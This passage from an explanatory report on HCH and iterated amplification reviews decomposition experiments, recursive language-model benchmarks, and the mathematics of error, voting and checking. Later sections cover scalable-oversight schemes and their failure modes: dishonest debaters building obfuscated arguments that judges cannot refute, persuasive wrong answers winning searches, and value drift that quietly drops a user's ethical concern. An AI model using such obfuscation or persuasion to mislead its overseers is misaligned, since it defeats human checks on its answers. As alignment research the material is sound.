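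The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. He meant immature adults, as a reader of the whole review could tell, partly because one of them has a degree. But the evidence was scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters, and no 200-character quotation could correct the first impression. In another review, a paragraph praised a film by describing the small humiliations its heroine endures: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver pumping out smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger who spoils a plot twist in the book she is reading. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence in it shows much about whether the film is good.

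Ought hoped that larger trees would leave room for such nuances, but the simplest remedy is to let one person read the whole review, which takes about four minutes. Any copy of Hugh who has a day to work could do that, so these failures would not occur in his tree. They would return if the evidence on a subject were scattered across more pages than he could read in a day.

A LessWrong commenter observed that Ought tended to choose tasks whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than tasks whose failure would count heavily against the hypothesis that thinking can be divided. For example, it asked people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Disappointing results on such ambitious tasks are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

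### Training models to do the small tasks

While Ought worked with people, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei (2018) trained neural networks to take the copies' place, using algorithmic puzzles such as finding the shortest route through a network of points. A program combined the model's replies to easier questions into answers to harder ones, and the model learned from those answers without seeing the correct ones. It learned the puzzles about as well as a model that had seen the correct answers, so training can approximate a tree. But the researchers supplied the method of dividing the puzzles, and they chose puzzles for which they knew a good method.

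Jeff Wu and colleagues (2021), at OpenAI, divided up the task of summarizing whole books. Their model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book. People could judge each small step without reading the rest. Most of the finished summaries were worse than those by human readers, and they often read more like a list of events than an account of the story. Something similar had happened with Ebert's favourable paragraph, whose meaning was lost when its sentences were read one at a time.

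### Language models that consult language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model choose how to divide the work. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers get worse as the text gets longer, even within the limit. The system therefore keeps the long text in a programming environment. The root model receives the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing parts of it, then writes short programs to explore it. These programs can send any passage to another model with a question. The root thus handles the text much as Hugh handles an unopened envelope. Ought had already considered, in its taxonomy, having a worker write a simple program to combine replies.

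Zhang and colleagues compared trees of different sizes with several methods that do not divide the work. They count only rounds of consultation, so their "depth 1" has two levels in this report's terms. Two of their four kinds of task were multiple-choice questions about a large body of computer code and questions whose answers had to be pieced together from 1,000 documents. In the third, the labelling task, a model had to sort nearly every entry in a long list by type and then count the types. In the fourth, the pairs task, it had to compare nearly every pair of entries in such a list, as the 45 copies did with pairs of chapters in the flood-barrier report. The scores, out of 100, are for GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of 2025.

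| Method | Code | 1,000 documents | Labelling | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarizing | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, one level | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system, two levels | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive system, three levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
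| Recursive system, four levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone is a poor baseline for the first two tasks because the text often did not fit in its context window. The one-level version is a better baseline because it has the text in the programming environment but cannot consult another model. Any improvement in the rows below it therefore comes from consultation. That improvement is at most eight points for code and documents, and an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file scored highest on the documents.

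Consultation matters much more when almost every entry counts. It raised the labelling score from 36 to 58 and the pairs score from 43.9 to 76. GPT-5 could read the lists in the pairs task in full, so a limit on input length does not explain its score of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues observed that another model, Qwen3-Coder, had each line labelled separately when it could use consultation, but had to resort to keyword searches when it could not. However, the pairs task had only 20 questions, and both tasks divide into a very large number of very easy pieces.

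Qwen3-Coder gained much less from extra levels. Its labelling score was 43.5 with one level, 48 with two, 26 with three and 32 with four, although it improved on the documents. Zhang and colleagues blame its frequent programming errors, which spread when the models it consulted also had to write programs. More levels help only if the worker is good enough at delegating, as Christiano's example of the four-year-old suggests.

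*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) finds a smaller benefit, and concludes that recursion adds little to these systems' performance. On the code questions, Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 20 to 53.8 when it could explore the text by writing programs, and to 59.8 when it could also consult copies of itself. A version that reviewed its own uncertainty instead of consulting copies did about as well. Zhang and colleagues reported that the same model scored 66 without consultation and 56 with two levels of it. The two papers disagree about whether consultation helps on this task, which suggests that differences of this size mean little.

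Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the original study with two newer open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added a third level. On the easy task of finding one item hidden in a long text, both models scored 100 per cent alone. DeepSeek fell to 85 with two levels and 70 with three, and its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. On the labelling task, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 to 60 and then 55. DeepSeek found the answers to that task alone but scored 0 because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Its apparent improvement to 42.1 with two levels is therefore misleading, and it fell to 33.7 with three. Wang ran each condition once, with 20 questions, so each question is worth five points.

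In one of Wang's failures, the items hidden in the text were "magic numbers", and DeepSeek with three levels replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and had nothing to do with the text. A copy of Hugh who received the question without the text, and did not think to say so, could make the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also tried problems that need long reasoning with many interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7 per cent. The recursive system with two levels solved 50.6 per cent, and 65.6 per cent when the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems. On the mathematical problems, the recursive system scored 5.6 without hints and 32 with them, compared with 26 for GPT-5.2 alone. In chess it scored 93 even without hints, compared with 36.6 for GPT-5.2 alone, though some of that gain may be due to programming, which GPT-5.2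 alone could not use. The maths results fit Christiano's emphasis on questions about method, since the recursive system did far worse than GPT-5.2 alone without good advice on how to split the problem, and somewhat better with it. The researchers supplied that advice, whereas in HCH it would have to come from another copy of Hugh.

None of these trees had more than four levels. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in its theoretical model, a fixed number of levels gives no advantage over a single undivided context, while an unlimited number gives an exponential advantage. The gains on the labelling and pairs tasks therefore probably arose because real models handle short texts better than long ones. The exponential advantage would need much deeper trees, and Wang's models were already getting worse at three levels.

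### From strangers and models to copies of Hugh

A tree of Hughs would have some advantages over Ought's participants. The copies would share whatever practice Hugh had before he was copied, and they would use the same shorthand, so when one writes "fairly safe", the others would know what he means. Copies who received the same step of an argument would also disagree less widely than Ought's judges did, though they might all be wrong. So if strangers can solve a problem in fragments, that is some evidence that Hugh could too, and he might succeed even if they fail.

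A relay team of strangers has one advantage over a team of Hugh's copies, who know only what Hugh knows and what they can look up. The strangers might include somebody who has studied number theory for ten years, and one good note from that person could help more than everything else on the page. If an experiment with a mixed team succeeded, researchers would need to check whether the success came from dividing the work or from one well-informed participant.

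Language models are closer to the definition in other respects. Engineers can start the same model afresh as often as they like, with no memory of its other calls, which nobody can do with a person. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes an arrangement close to weak HCH, in which a model opens a separate page for each subproblem, works only from that page, and sends back only the answer. The GPT-5 results above are a looser match, because GPT-5 consulted copies of GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, rather than copies of itself.

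Models also make some mistakes that a careful person would not, and these are weak evidence against a tree of Hughs. For example, Hugh would probably notice that nobody had given him the text containing the magic numbers, and would say so in his reply. The maths result is stronger evidence, because a careful person can also choose a bad way to divide a problem he does not yet understand.

None of this settles the argument about calculus, because GPT-5 learned calculus and general relativity in training, so every call starts with a fluency that Slepnev's copies would have to acquire in a day. If a tree of such models derived Einstein's equations, it would prove little about a tree of people who had never seen a derivative. Researchers could run a fairer test with a model whose training left out some subject entirely. They would give each call only a short working period and check whether the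 tree could develop the subject and then use it. They would also need to let one copy of the model study for much longer without dividing the work, since HCH is supposed to match that kind of thinker.

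## How mistakes accumulate and when checking removes them

Even when a problem divides cleanly, a tree of copies gives Hugh many chances to make a mistake. Suppose he misreads a table or drops a minus sign on one question in every hundred. That error rate would seem low for one person, but whether it is low enough for the tree depends on how much its answers rely on one another.

### One slip in a hundred

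This example uses a tree with ten levels, in which every copy above the leaves asks two questions and needs both replies to be right. Each copy, including the root and the leaves, has a 1 per cent chance (ε) of making a mistake in his own part of the work. The mistakes are independent and never cancel each other. Real deliberation is messier, so the numbers only illustrate how errors spread.

The tree has 1,023 copies, and the root's answer is right only if none of them makes a mistake. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁰²³, or about 3 in 100,000. With five levels the root would be wrong 27 per cent of the time, and with three levels 7 per cent.

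The illustration fits a proof or a long calculation, where everything depends on every step. For many other questions, one mistake matters less. When Hugh compares 9,000 neighbourhoods on 30 features each, one wrong crime figure will usually leave him with the same choice or one nearly as good. Even for these questions, some copies matter more than others. Ought points out that a mistake by the worker at the top makes the whole answer wrong. That worker can delegate most of the task, but still has to divide it well.

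### Three copies for every question

Now suppose each copy puts every question to three copies and accepts the majority's answer. Each of the three has his own copies below him, so they share no sub-answers. If *e* is the chance that one copy's answer is wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

*m* = 3*e*² − 2*e*³

A copy one level up is right only if he doesn't slip and both majorities are right. His chance of being wrong is therefore

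*e*′ = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − *m*)²

If the leaves are wrong 1 per cent of the time, the root's error rate settles near 1.07 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the root's own mistakes, since nobody votes on his work. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that the root is wrong.

| Levels | 1% slips, no voting | 1% slips, voting | 5% slips, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 27 | 1.07 | 8.3 |
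| 10 | 99.997 | 1.07 | 9.8 |
| 20 | almost 100 | 1.07 | 13 |
| 30 | almost 100 | 1.07 | 68 |

The protection fails once copies make mistakes more than about 4.7 per cent of the time. Above that rate, the error no longer settles at a low level, and with enough levels in the tree the root is almost certainly wrong. The failure is slow to appear. If copies make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, someone who tested trees of up to twenty levels would see the root's error rate rise from 5 to 13 per cent and might reasonably expect it to level off.

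Voting also requires many more copies. Each copy now consults six others instead of two, so ten levels need about 12 million copies. Most of them are needed because all the work below a question is redone for each of its three voters. If every copy who receives the same question divides it in the same way, the voters can share the sub-answers that earlier votes have settled. Seven voters for each of the 1,022 questions below the root, plus the root himself, make 7,155 copies, and the error is about 1.03 per cent. With only three voters per question, this shared version would leave the root wrong 27 per cent of the time, because a wrong majority anywhere now misleads everyone above it.

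The mathematics is older than HCH. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could work dependably when each of its parts sometimes fails. His basic part takes three inputs and outputs the majority signal, except that with probability ε it outputs the opposite. If each input is wrong with probability *η*, the output can be wrong with probability as high as ε + 3*η*, so errors grow with every stage. But if the three inputs should all carry the same signal and they fail independently, the bound falls to ε + 3*η*², which can be smaller than *η*. Von Neumann's method is to run three copies of each stage and keep restoring those conditions.

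Von Neumann's parts can't reduce errors if they fail one time in six or more, and his full construction needs a failure rate below 0.73 per cent. This limit is stricter than the 4.7 per cent above because his vote-counters fail as often as his other parts, while Hugh's copies count votes perfectly. Each extra stage also roughly triples the number of parts, so he called the procedure impractical and turned to a design that carries each signal on a large bundle of lines.

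Hajek and Weller later proved that an error rate of one in six is the exact limit for three-input parts arranged in a tree, as Evans and Schulman (2003) recount in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*. At or above that rate, no such tree can reliably compute every function. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to any odd number of inputs. With five, the limit rises to about 23 per cent. Hugh can read far more than five yes/no signals in a day, so neither figure is a limit for him, but it is still true that redundancy helps only workers who are already reliable enough.

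Christiano calls the corresponding problem for deliberation *reliability amplification*, the problem of combining workers who usually behave well into a group that does so more dependably. In 2016 he proposed a group of three such workers who talk and then each suggest an action. Each worker approves any of the three suggestions he likes, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. If one worker in a hundred is bad, two of the three will be bad about 3 times in 10,000.

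The two good workers still have to recognize a good suggestion, which is harder than counting matching signals. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each worker choosing among the hundred at random. Two good workers will then rarely suggest the same answer, and if they cannot tell the good answers from the bad one, the error rate stays at 1 per cent. He also warns that a bad worker who is much cleverer than the others could sway the discussion. Copies of Hugh are equally clever, so that danger is small inside an ideal tree. But discussing suggestions leaves them less time to come up with them.

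### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models asked for the whole solution at once succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

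Meyerson and colleagues had each call to the model make a single move. The call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it had to return the next move and the new position. The calls therefore formed a chain rather than a branching tree. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Without voting, it made an error roughly once in a thousand moves, so a run would probably go wrong within the first few thousand.

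For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes (*k* = 3). If errors were independent and occurred once in a thousand answers, the chance of finishing all the moves without a mistake would be about 99.9 per cent. At an error rate of one in a hundred, it would be only 34 per cent, but requiring a lead of four votes would raise it to 99 per cent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, *s*, so the total work grows as *s* ln *s*. The work grows much more slowly than if it tripled at every level, because each vote settles one move and every later worker starts from the result.

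The system made every move correctly. It also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format, since the model tended to write at length when its reasoning was confused. Discarding these replies mattered mainly because the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves in the whole puzzle. Under looser rules about length and format, this happened on many more moves. Most moves needed only the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds for no apparent reason.

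This is strong evidence that voting can keep a very long chain of simple steps correct, but the Towers of Hanoi is an especially favourable case. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to divide the problem. A short description of the disks captures everything that matters about earlier moves. Each position has one correct next move under the strategy, so correct answers match exactly and a program can count them. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the correct move for every position in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose *k* accordingly, which nobody could do for Hugh's questions about surgery.

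Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and claim success only for the first. In early trials of a more general version, the model also proposed ways to split up multiplications of large numbers and voted on the proposals. They call those results promising. Even for carrying out a plan, they assume that each step is small enough that the right answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely.

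### Mistakes that every copy makes

Hugh's copies will often violate that assumption because they are all the same person. Unless the simulation includes some randomness, three copies given the same words will give the same answer, so voting among them is useless. Variation has to be introduced, for example by copying Hugh at slightly different times or by wording the question in several ways. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for the same purpose. But copies of Hugh made an hour apart share nearly all their habits of thought, so they are still likely to make many of the same mistakes.

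Suppose a trial reports that complications affect one eye in a hundred, and Hugh plans to have both eyes done. Seven times in ten, he reads this as one patient in a hundred. Let *a* be the chance that he gets such a question right by himself, here 30 per cent. Each copy thinks for himself a fifth of the time and otherwise accepts the majority answer of three copies, so his chance *p* of being right satisfies

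*p* = 0.2*a* + 0.8(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

This equation has only one fixed point for the values used here. When *a* is 70 per cent, *p* is about 93 per cent, and when *a* is 30 per cent, *p* is about 7 per cent. Voting among the three copies makes the rarer answer even rarer, and on the question about complications the rarer answer is correct.

Suppose Hugh has a 70 per cent chance of being right on half of his questions and a 30 per cent chance on the other half. Overall he is right half the time, with or without voting. But under voting nearly all the copies agree on every question, so a root who treats agreement as evidence will become far more confident without being more accurate.

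*Universality and security amplification* draws a similar distinction. It imagines many copies of Paul working on a problem together. One day in a million, a copy might by chance feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed. Reliability amplification deals with such chance failures, because a large group is very unlikely to contain two such copies at once. But some situations might themselves cause the failure, which would put every copy that meets them at risk together.

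Software engineers met this problem when they tried to guard against faults by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, stress that agreement between versions is different from correctness. The difference is greatest when there are few possible outputs, since any two versions that get a yes/no question wrong give the same answer. If Hugh asks for a written calculation instead of a yes or no, copies will seldom write the same wrong thing by chance, though they still will if they share a misconception.

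Different people would make different mistakes, and an eye surgeon in the tree would probably read the trial correctly. But the tree would then show what Hugh and the surgeon would conclude together, rather than what Hugh would conclude alone. Hugh can get some of the same benefit by looking up what surgeons have written, but only if he suspects that he needs to.

### Checking an answer instead of repeating it

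For some questions, Hugh can recognize a right answer much more reliably than he can produce one. In the puzzle about the street of houses, two sums were enough to check a proposed answer. He can just as easily check a proposed factor of a large number, or check a timetable for clashes.

Suppose a checker rejects 95 per cent of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of right ones. Copies keep trying until he accepts an answer, and each attempt and check is independent of the others. His approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If 30 per cent of attempts are right, the odds rise from 3:7 to 57:7, so the accepted answer is right 89 per cent of the time, whereas voting reduced the same initial accuracy to 7 per cent.

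The effect of checking depends on what Hugh does when the checker objects. If his answers to yes/no questions are 99 per cent accurate and he reverses an answer whenever the checker objects, he will overturn many right answers and end up wrong 5 per cent of the time. If he instead tries again after each objection, he will be wrong only about once in 2,000. In the Arbital essay on considered judgment, Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts and says the critical question is whether a correcting step introduces more errors than it removes. His intuition is that a careful person can remove errors faster than they appear.

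He would have each copy write down its planned next step, ask another copy whether that step might introduce an error, and adjust the plan. Copies would also run the same comparison in different ways to see whether the results match. A check helps against a shared misconception only when it uses a method that the misconception doesn't affect. For example, using the hospital's records to work out how many patients had complications would expose Hugh's mistake about eyes, but asking him to reread the same sentence would not.

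Ought describes failures that no local check will find, because each worker does something sensible with what they can see. For example, when one leaf reports complications per eye and another reports them per patient, any number of copies can check either report alone and approve it, because only someone who sees both can find the mismatch.

Checking an answer is also not always easier than finding it. A copy who finds a factor of a number can show it to the checker, but if he reports that the number is prime, the checker has to repeat the search unless the copy knows some theory that settles the matter. Other answers, such as whether Hugh would be happier without glasses, can't be checked by calculation. Repeated checking also favours any wrong answer that appeals to the checker, as in the search for the best X.

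### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When there is no quick test for his answer, a copy can support it with an argument and let others check the steps. Each step may be easy to judge even when the whole argument is far too long for anyone to check in full. Designers of debate hoped that an opponent could point to the faulty step, so that the judge would need to check only that step.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested this with people arguing about physics problems, such as the behaviour of an iceberg or a ball on a string. They found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but the dishonest side could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

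Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a product of two primes that is too large for anyone to factor in practice. The dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors apart from itself. He picks a number X and claims that there are no such factors below X and none above it. The honest debater can quickly test that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of the claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range until the honest one would have to factor the number to answer. Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would fool a judge for long, since a judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it.

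The physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, the dishonest debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if the answer he has to defend is right, and about as likely to be true as false if that answer is wrong. He argues that the claim supports his answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After several rounds, he either has a true claim to defend or has collected plausible false claims that let him argue for almost anything, even if he doesn't know which claims are false.

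Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of two honest argument trees and already had around 30 claims in each. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single small claim. Whether the argument is honest or not, one debater tells the judge that a flaw is unlikely, the other says there is probably one somewhere, and nearly every step the judge examines is sound.

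Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if they could find its flaws by checking steps at random. An argument meets this condition if it is short enough to check, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. Suppose an argument has a million steps. If one bad step is enough to overturn the conclusion, a thousand random checks have one chance in a thousand of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when a tenth of the steps are bad, 44 random checks will find at least one of them 99 times in 100.

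They expect the same limit to apply to iterated amplification, and it applies to a tree of Hughs as well. His copies have no wish to deceive him, but one of them may find an obfuscated argument online or build one by accident from plausible guesses. A tree with enough copies to examine every step will find the flaw if Hugh would recognize it. A tree with too few copies will not, so its root should not trust the argument even if every report he receives is favourable. He also could not trust sound arguments of the same length and fragility. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this would happen often with capable AI systems, because a computation that is short in the system's own terms can become impossibly long when written out in steps a person can judge.

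### Putting a probability on each claim

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Her opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether she thinks his probability is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim until they reach something small enough for a human to judge. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

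Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw again one level down, his error there is about a hundredth. An obfuscated argument gains her very little because she cannot show where the estimator is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, whatever the prover does, some estimator using not much more computation than she does can keep her average gains close to what her true answers deserve.

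An honest prover is sure of winning only if two further conditions hold. She must be able to answer every subquestion her argument could raise, and the argument must be *stable*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a small probability δ of being changed from its true value, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρδ. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of all studies support. To reverse the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

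A conclusion that needs all its subclaims is the least stable kind. This section's opening example, in which each answer needs two correct sub-answers, has a ρ of 2, the highest possible for two subclaims. The reward a truthful prover can count on shrinks by that factor at each level, so over ten levels it falls to 1/1,024. The estimator must keep a dishonest prover's gains well below this, and under the theorem, the work grows with the square of the precision required. This square alone exceeds a million, although the whole tree has only 1,023 copies to check. The protocol saves work when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each level. But the work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, and with ten subclaims the relevant factor is about a billion.

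If a true argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it along with the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and it probably is when the alternative is to act on a bad argument. But the protocol can't show what Hugh would conclude when the only good argument is a long chain in which every link matters. The theorem is also recent, and the July 2026 revision corrects an earlier preprint's definition of stability, which broke the main proof.

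The proof assumes that the human judges the smallest claims correctly. If Hugh is the judge and misreads complications per eye as complications per patient, the prover's best strategy is to argue for the figure Hugh will accept, and an estimator's best strategy is to predict his mistake.

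## How values and persuasive errors can drift through the tree

A debater who knows that Hugh confuses eyes with patients can deliberately exploit the confusion, but in a tree the same thing can happen without anyone intending it. Replies that appeal to one of Hugh's weaknesses reach the root more often than others because he is more likely to pass them on. If the weakness concerns what he cares about, the tree's answers may come to express values that he would reject, which is called *value drift*.

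Voting or checking tends to remove random slips, because if one copy drops a minus sign, another probably will not. But the copies share the leanings that cause drift, so voting reinforces it. Drift is also harder to recognize than a factual error, because a change in values can be an improvement. A wrong complication rate is wrong whatever Hugh thinks of it, but a man who gives up revenge after a long talk may be glad his values changed. A change in values is drift only if the person who began the process would not endorse it.

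Each fresh copy starts the day as Hugh was when he was copied and stops after one reply, so his values can't drift over ten thousand years of living, as a solitary thinker's could. If the tree's answers still express values different from Hugh's, the difference must come from how copies word their questions, what they read in the replies, or which answers a search selects. Strong HCH adds another source of drift because its copies can remember a long series of follow-up questions.

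### A concern that gets left out

Suppose Hugh owns two flats in the same building. An 80-year-old widow rents the lower one on a lease that runs until next winter, but Hugh would like his sister to have it by spring. He asks HCH how he could get the flat back by then without putting any pressure on his tenant.

The root asks a copy, "What are reasonable ways to encourage a tenant to leave early?" The copy knows nothing about the widow and takes "reasonable" to mean lawful and affordable. He asks a leaf, "Which lawful, inexpensive steps most often lead tenants to leave early?" The leaf reads some landlords' forums and reports that tenants often leave when building work starts next door. The copy then writes to the root, "Renovate the adjoining flat first. It's lawful, and tenants usually go within two months." The root meant to renovate the upper flat anyway, so he recommends starting now.

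Hugh's wish not to pressure his tenant was reduced to the word "reasonable" after one level and disappeared after two. All three copies had Hugh's conscience, but two of them did not know that an old woman was involved. The root did know, but he received the suggestion as advice about the order of building work. He may still realize that noise is a form of pressure, but this is less likely if the reply mentions only the renovation or if the harmful step is several levels further down.

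Hugh could attach his original wording to every question. This would preserve the concerns he wrote down, but not his dread of anything touching his eye, which he noticed only when he pictured the operation.

Christiano describes a more general version of the problem in *Universality and security amplification*. A group of copies asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the copies who answer the second are optimizing for a description. If the description omits something, they have no instruction to go back to the user and check. Christiano concludes that the people in the tree need not only to be sensible but also to understand which kinds of optimization cause this trouble. He considers that an unsolved theoretical problem.

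### Searching for the most convincing answer

Christiano warns in his Arbital essay that an exhaustive search may find an answer that is very persuasive but inaccurate. The size of the search affects how likely this is.

Suppose Hugh wants to give his savings to charity, and his copies hold a knockout tournament among proposals, with one copy judging each pair. One proposal in a hundred comes with a moving story but would do little good. Against a sound proposal, a moving story wins 60 per cent of the time. If *x* is the share of moving stories in one round, then their share in the next round is on average

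*x*′ = *x*² + 1.2*x*(1 − *x*)

The first term covers pairs in which both proposals are moving stories. The second covers mixed pairs, which occur with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*); the story wins 60 per cent of these.

With about a thousand proposals, the tournament takes ten rounds and a moving story wins 6 per cent of the time. A moving story wins 29 per cent of the time with a million proposals and 75 per cent with a billion. If three copies vote on each pair, the results get worse, because the majority prefers the story 65 per cent of the time.

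Someone who watched a few of these comparisons would see that the judge has a slight weakness for stories. The larger tree gives a worse answer despite doing more work, because it applies that weakness thirty times in a row. The example assumes that a story is equally likely to beat any sound proposal. If the best proposals were obviously good, they would be harder to beat in the later rounds, although the stories that lasted that long would also be the most moving.

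### The virus V

In the most extreme case Christiano imagines, an answer V is a virus that leads anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. If every answer were V, the answers would be consistent with one another and would satisfy the equation for considered judgment.

Christiano thinks such an extreme outcome is unlikely. Hugh probably wouldn't respond with a complicated virus to the questions he can answer directly, and it is unclear whether any answer could affect a reader this way. But Christiano admits that surprising answers become more plausible when copies search through many possibilities or when their questions run in a circle. Harmful effects could then spread through related questions even if no answer copied itself exactly or spread every time.

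A weaker virus might be a reply that leaves its reader a little too sure that one cause matters more than all others. Suppose each copy asks ten questions, and each bad reply has one chance in five of making the reader's own reply bad. If a fraction *x* of the replies from one level are bad, then the fraction one level up is

1 − (1 − 0.2*x*)¹⁰

which is about 2*x* when *x* is small. The bad replies therefore double their share at each level. If one leaf in a million starts the process, the root of a ten-level tree has about one chance in 2,000 of giving a bad answer. With thirty levels, the chance is 84 per cent.

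The share doubles because ten replies, each with a one in five chance of affecting their reader, do so twice on average. If each reply's chance is below one in ten, the share shrinks at each level and the virus dies out. A tree can therefore tolerate some persuasive errors, but a Hugh who asks more questions has to be harder to mislead.

This calculation wrongly assumes that the copies react independently. They are the same man, so a reply that misleads one will mislead every other copy who reads it under the same conditions.

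### What a chain of messages loses

Copies can lose what they have learned even if each reasons correctly. Suppose Hugh starts out 80 per cent sure that an operation is safe. One copy studies the evidence and concludes that it is risky. He tells the next copy in one word, but such messages give the wrong impression one time in four. The next copy allows for this and revises Hugh's starting opinion by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. He then chooses "safe" or "risky" at random, using the resulting probabilities, and sends his choice on in one word.

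The second copy in the chain settles on "safe" 66 per cent of the time, the third 78 per cent and the fourth 80 per cent, the figure Hugh started with. After three messages, almost everything the first copy found out has been lost. If each copy instead chose whichever answer he thought more likely, every copy after the first would say "safe".

This is an instance of a result by Griffiths and Kalish (2007) about *iterated learning*, in which each learner learns from what the previous learner produced. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarizes the result as a drift towards what the learners already expect and away from the evidence. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) notes that in this framework every learner begins with the same *prior*, or expectations before seeing any data. Its experiment imitates this by starting each round of training from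 the same original language model. Hugh's copies all begin with exactly the same prior.

This kind of drift leads back to Hugh's own opinions, so it does not give him anybody else's values. But HCH is supposed to correct those opinions where they are mistaken. If a copy discovers that bitterness is the reason Hugh wants green shoes outlawed, the copies above it may discount its message because they all start out believing that he means well.

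Psychologists have used chains of people to study what survives retelling since Bartlett's work of 1932. People in these chains do not always lose what their predecessors learned. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* describes an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021) in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved at nearly the same rate as individuals with unlimited lives, which is close to what Christiano hopes for from short-lived copies. But each player could test the message by playing the game, so new evidence entered the chain at every step. In a tree, new evidence enters mainly at the leaves, and in Slepnev's tree it must pass through nine messages to reach the root. Questions about values also lack a comparable test of whether the advice was right.

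Language models make much longer chains practical. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave 20 human-written texts to six models and had copies of the same model pass each text along for 50 steps. Every copy in a chain had the same task, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at each step, then compared the final values with the starting ones. An *attractor* is a value that chains tend towards wherever they begin, and it is stronger the less the final value depends on the starting one.

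The attractors were strongest when copies had to continue the text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, at a level near zero. The first step predicted later results poorly. On one task, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

These were fairly small models by today's standards, and toxicity and length are not values, but the difference between tasks still matters for Hugh. Values are more likely to enter through a question like "What should I care about here?", which leaves a copy much more room to add something than "What is the complication rate?" does. The change after the first step also means that checking one exchange between copies would not show what happens over nine.

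### Copies who remember the conversation

The long-lived copies in strong HCH are more like two instances of the same language model in conversation than players in a telephone game, because both speakers can see everything said so far.

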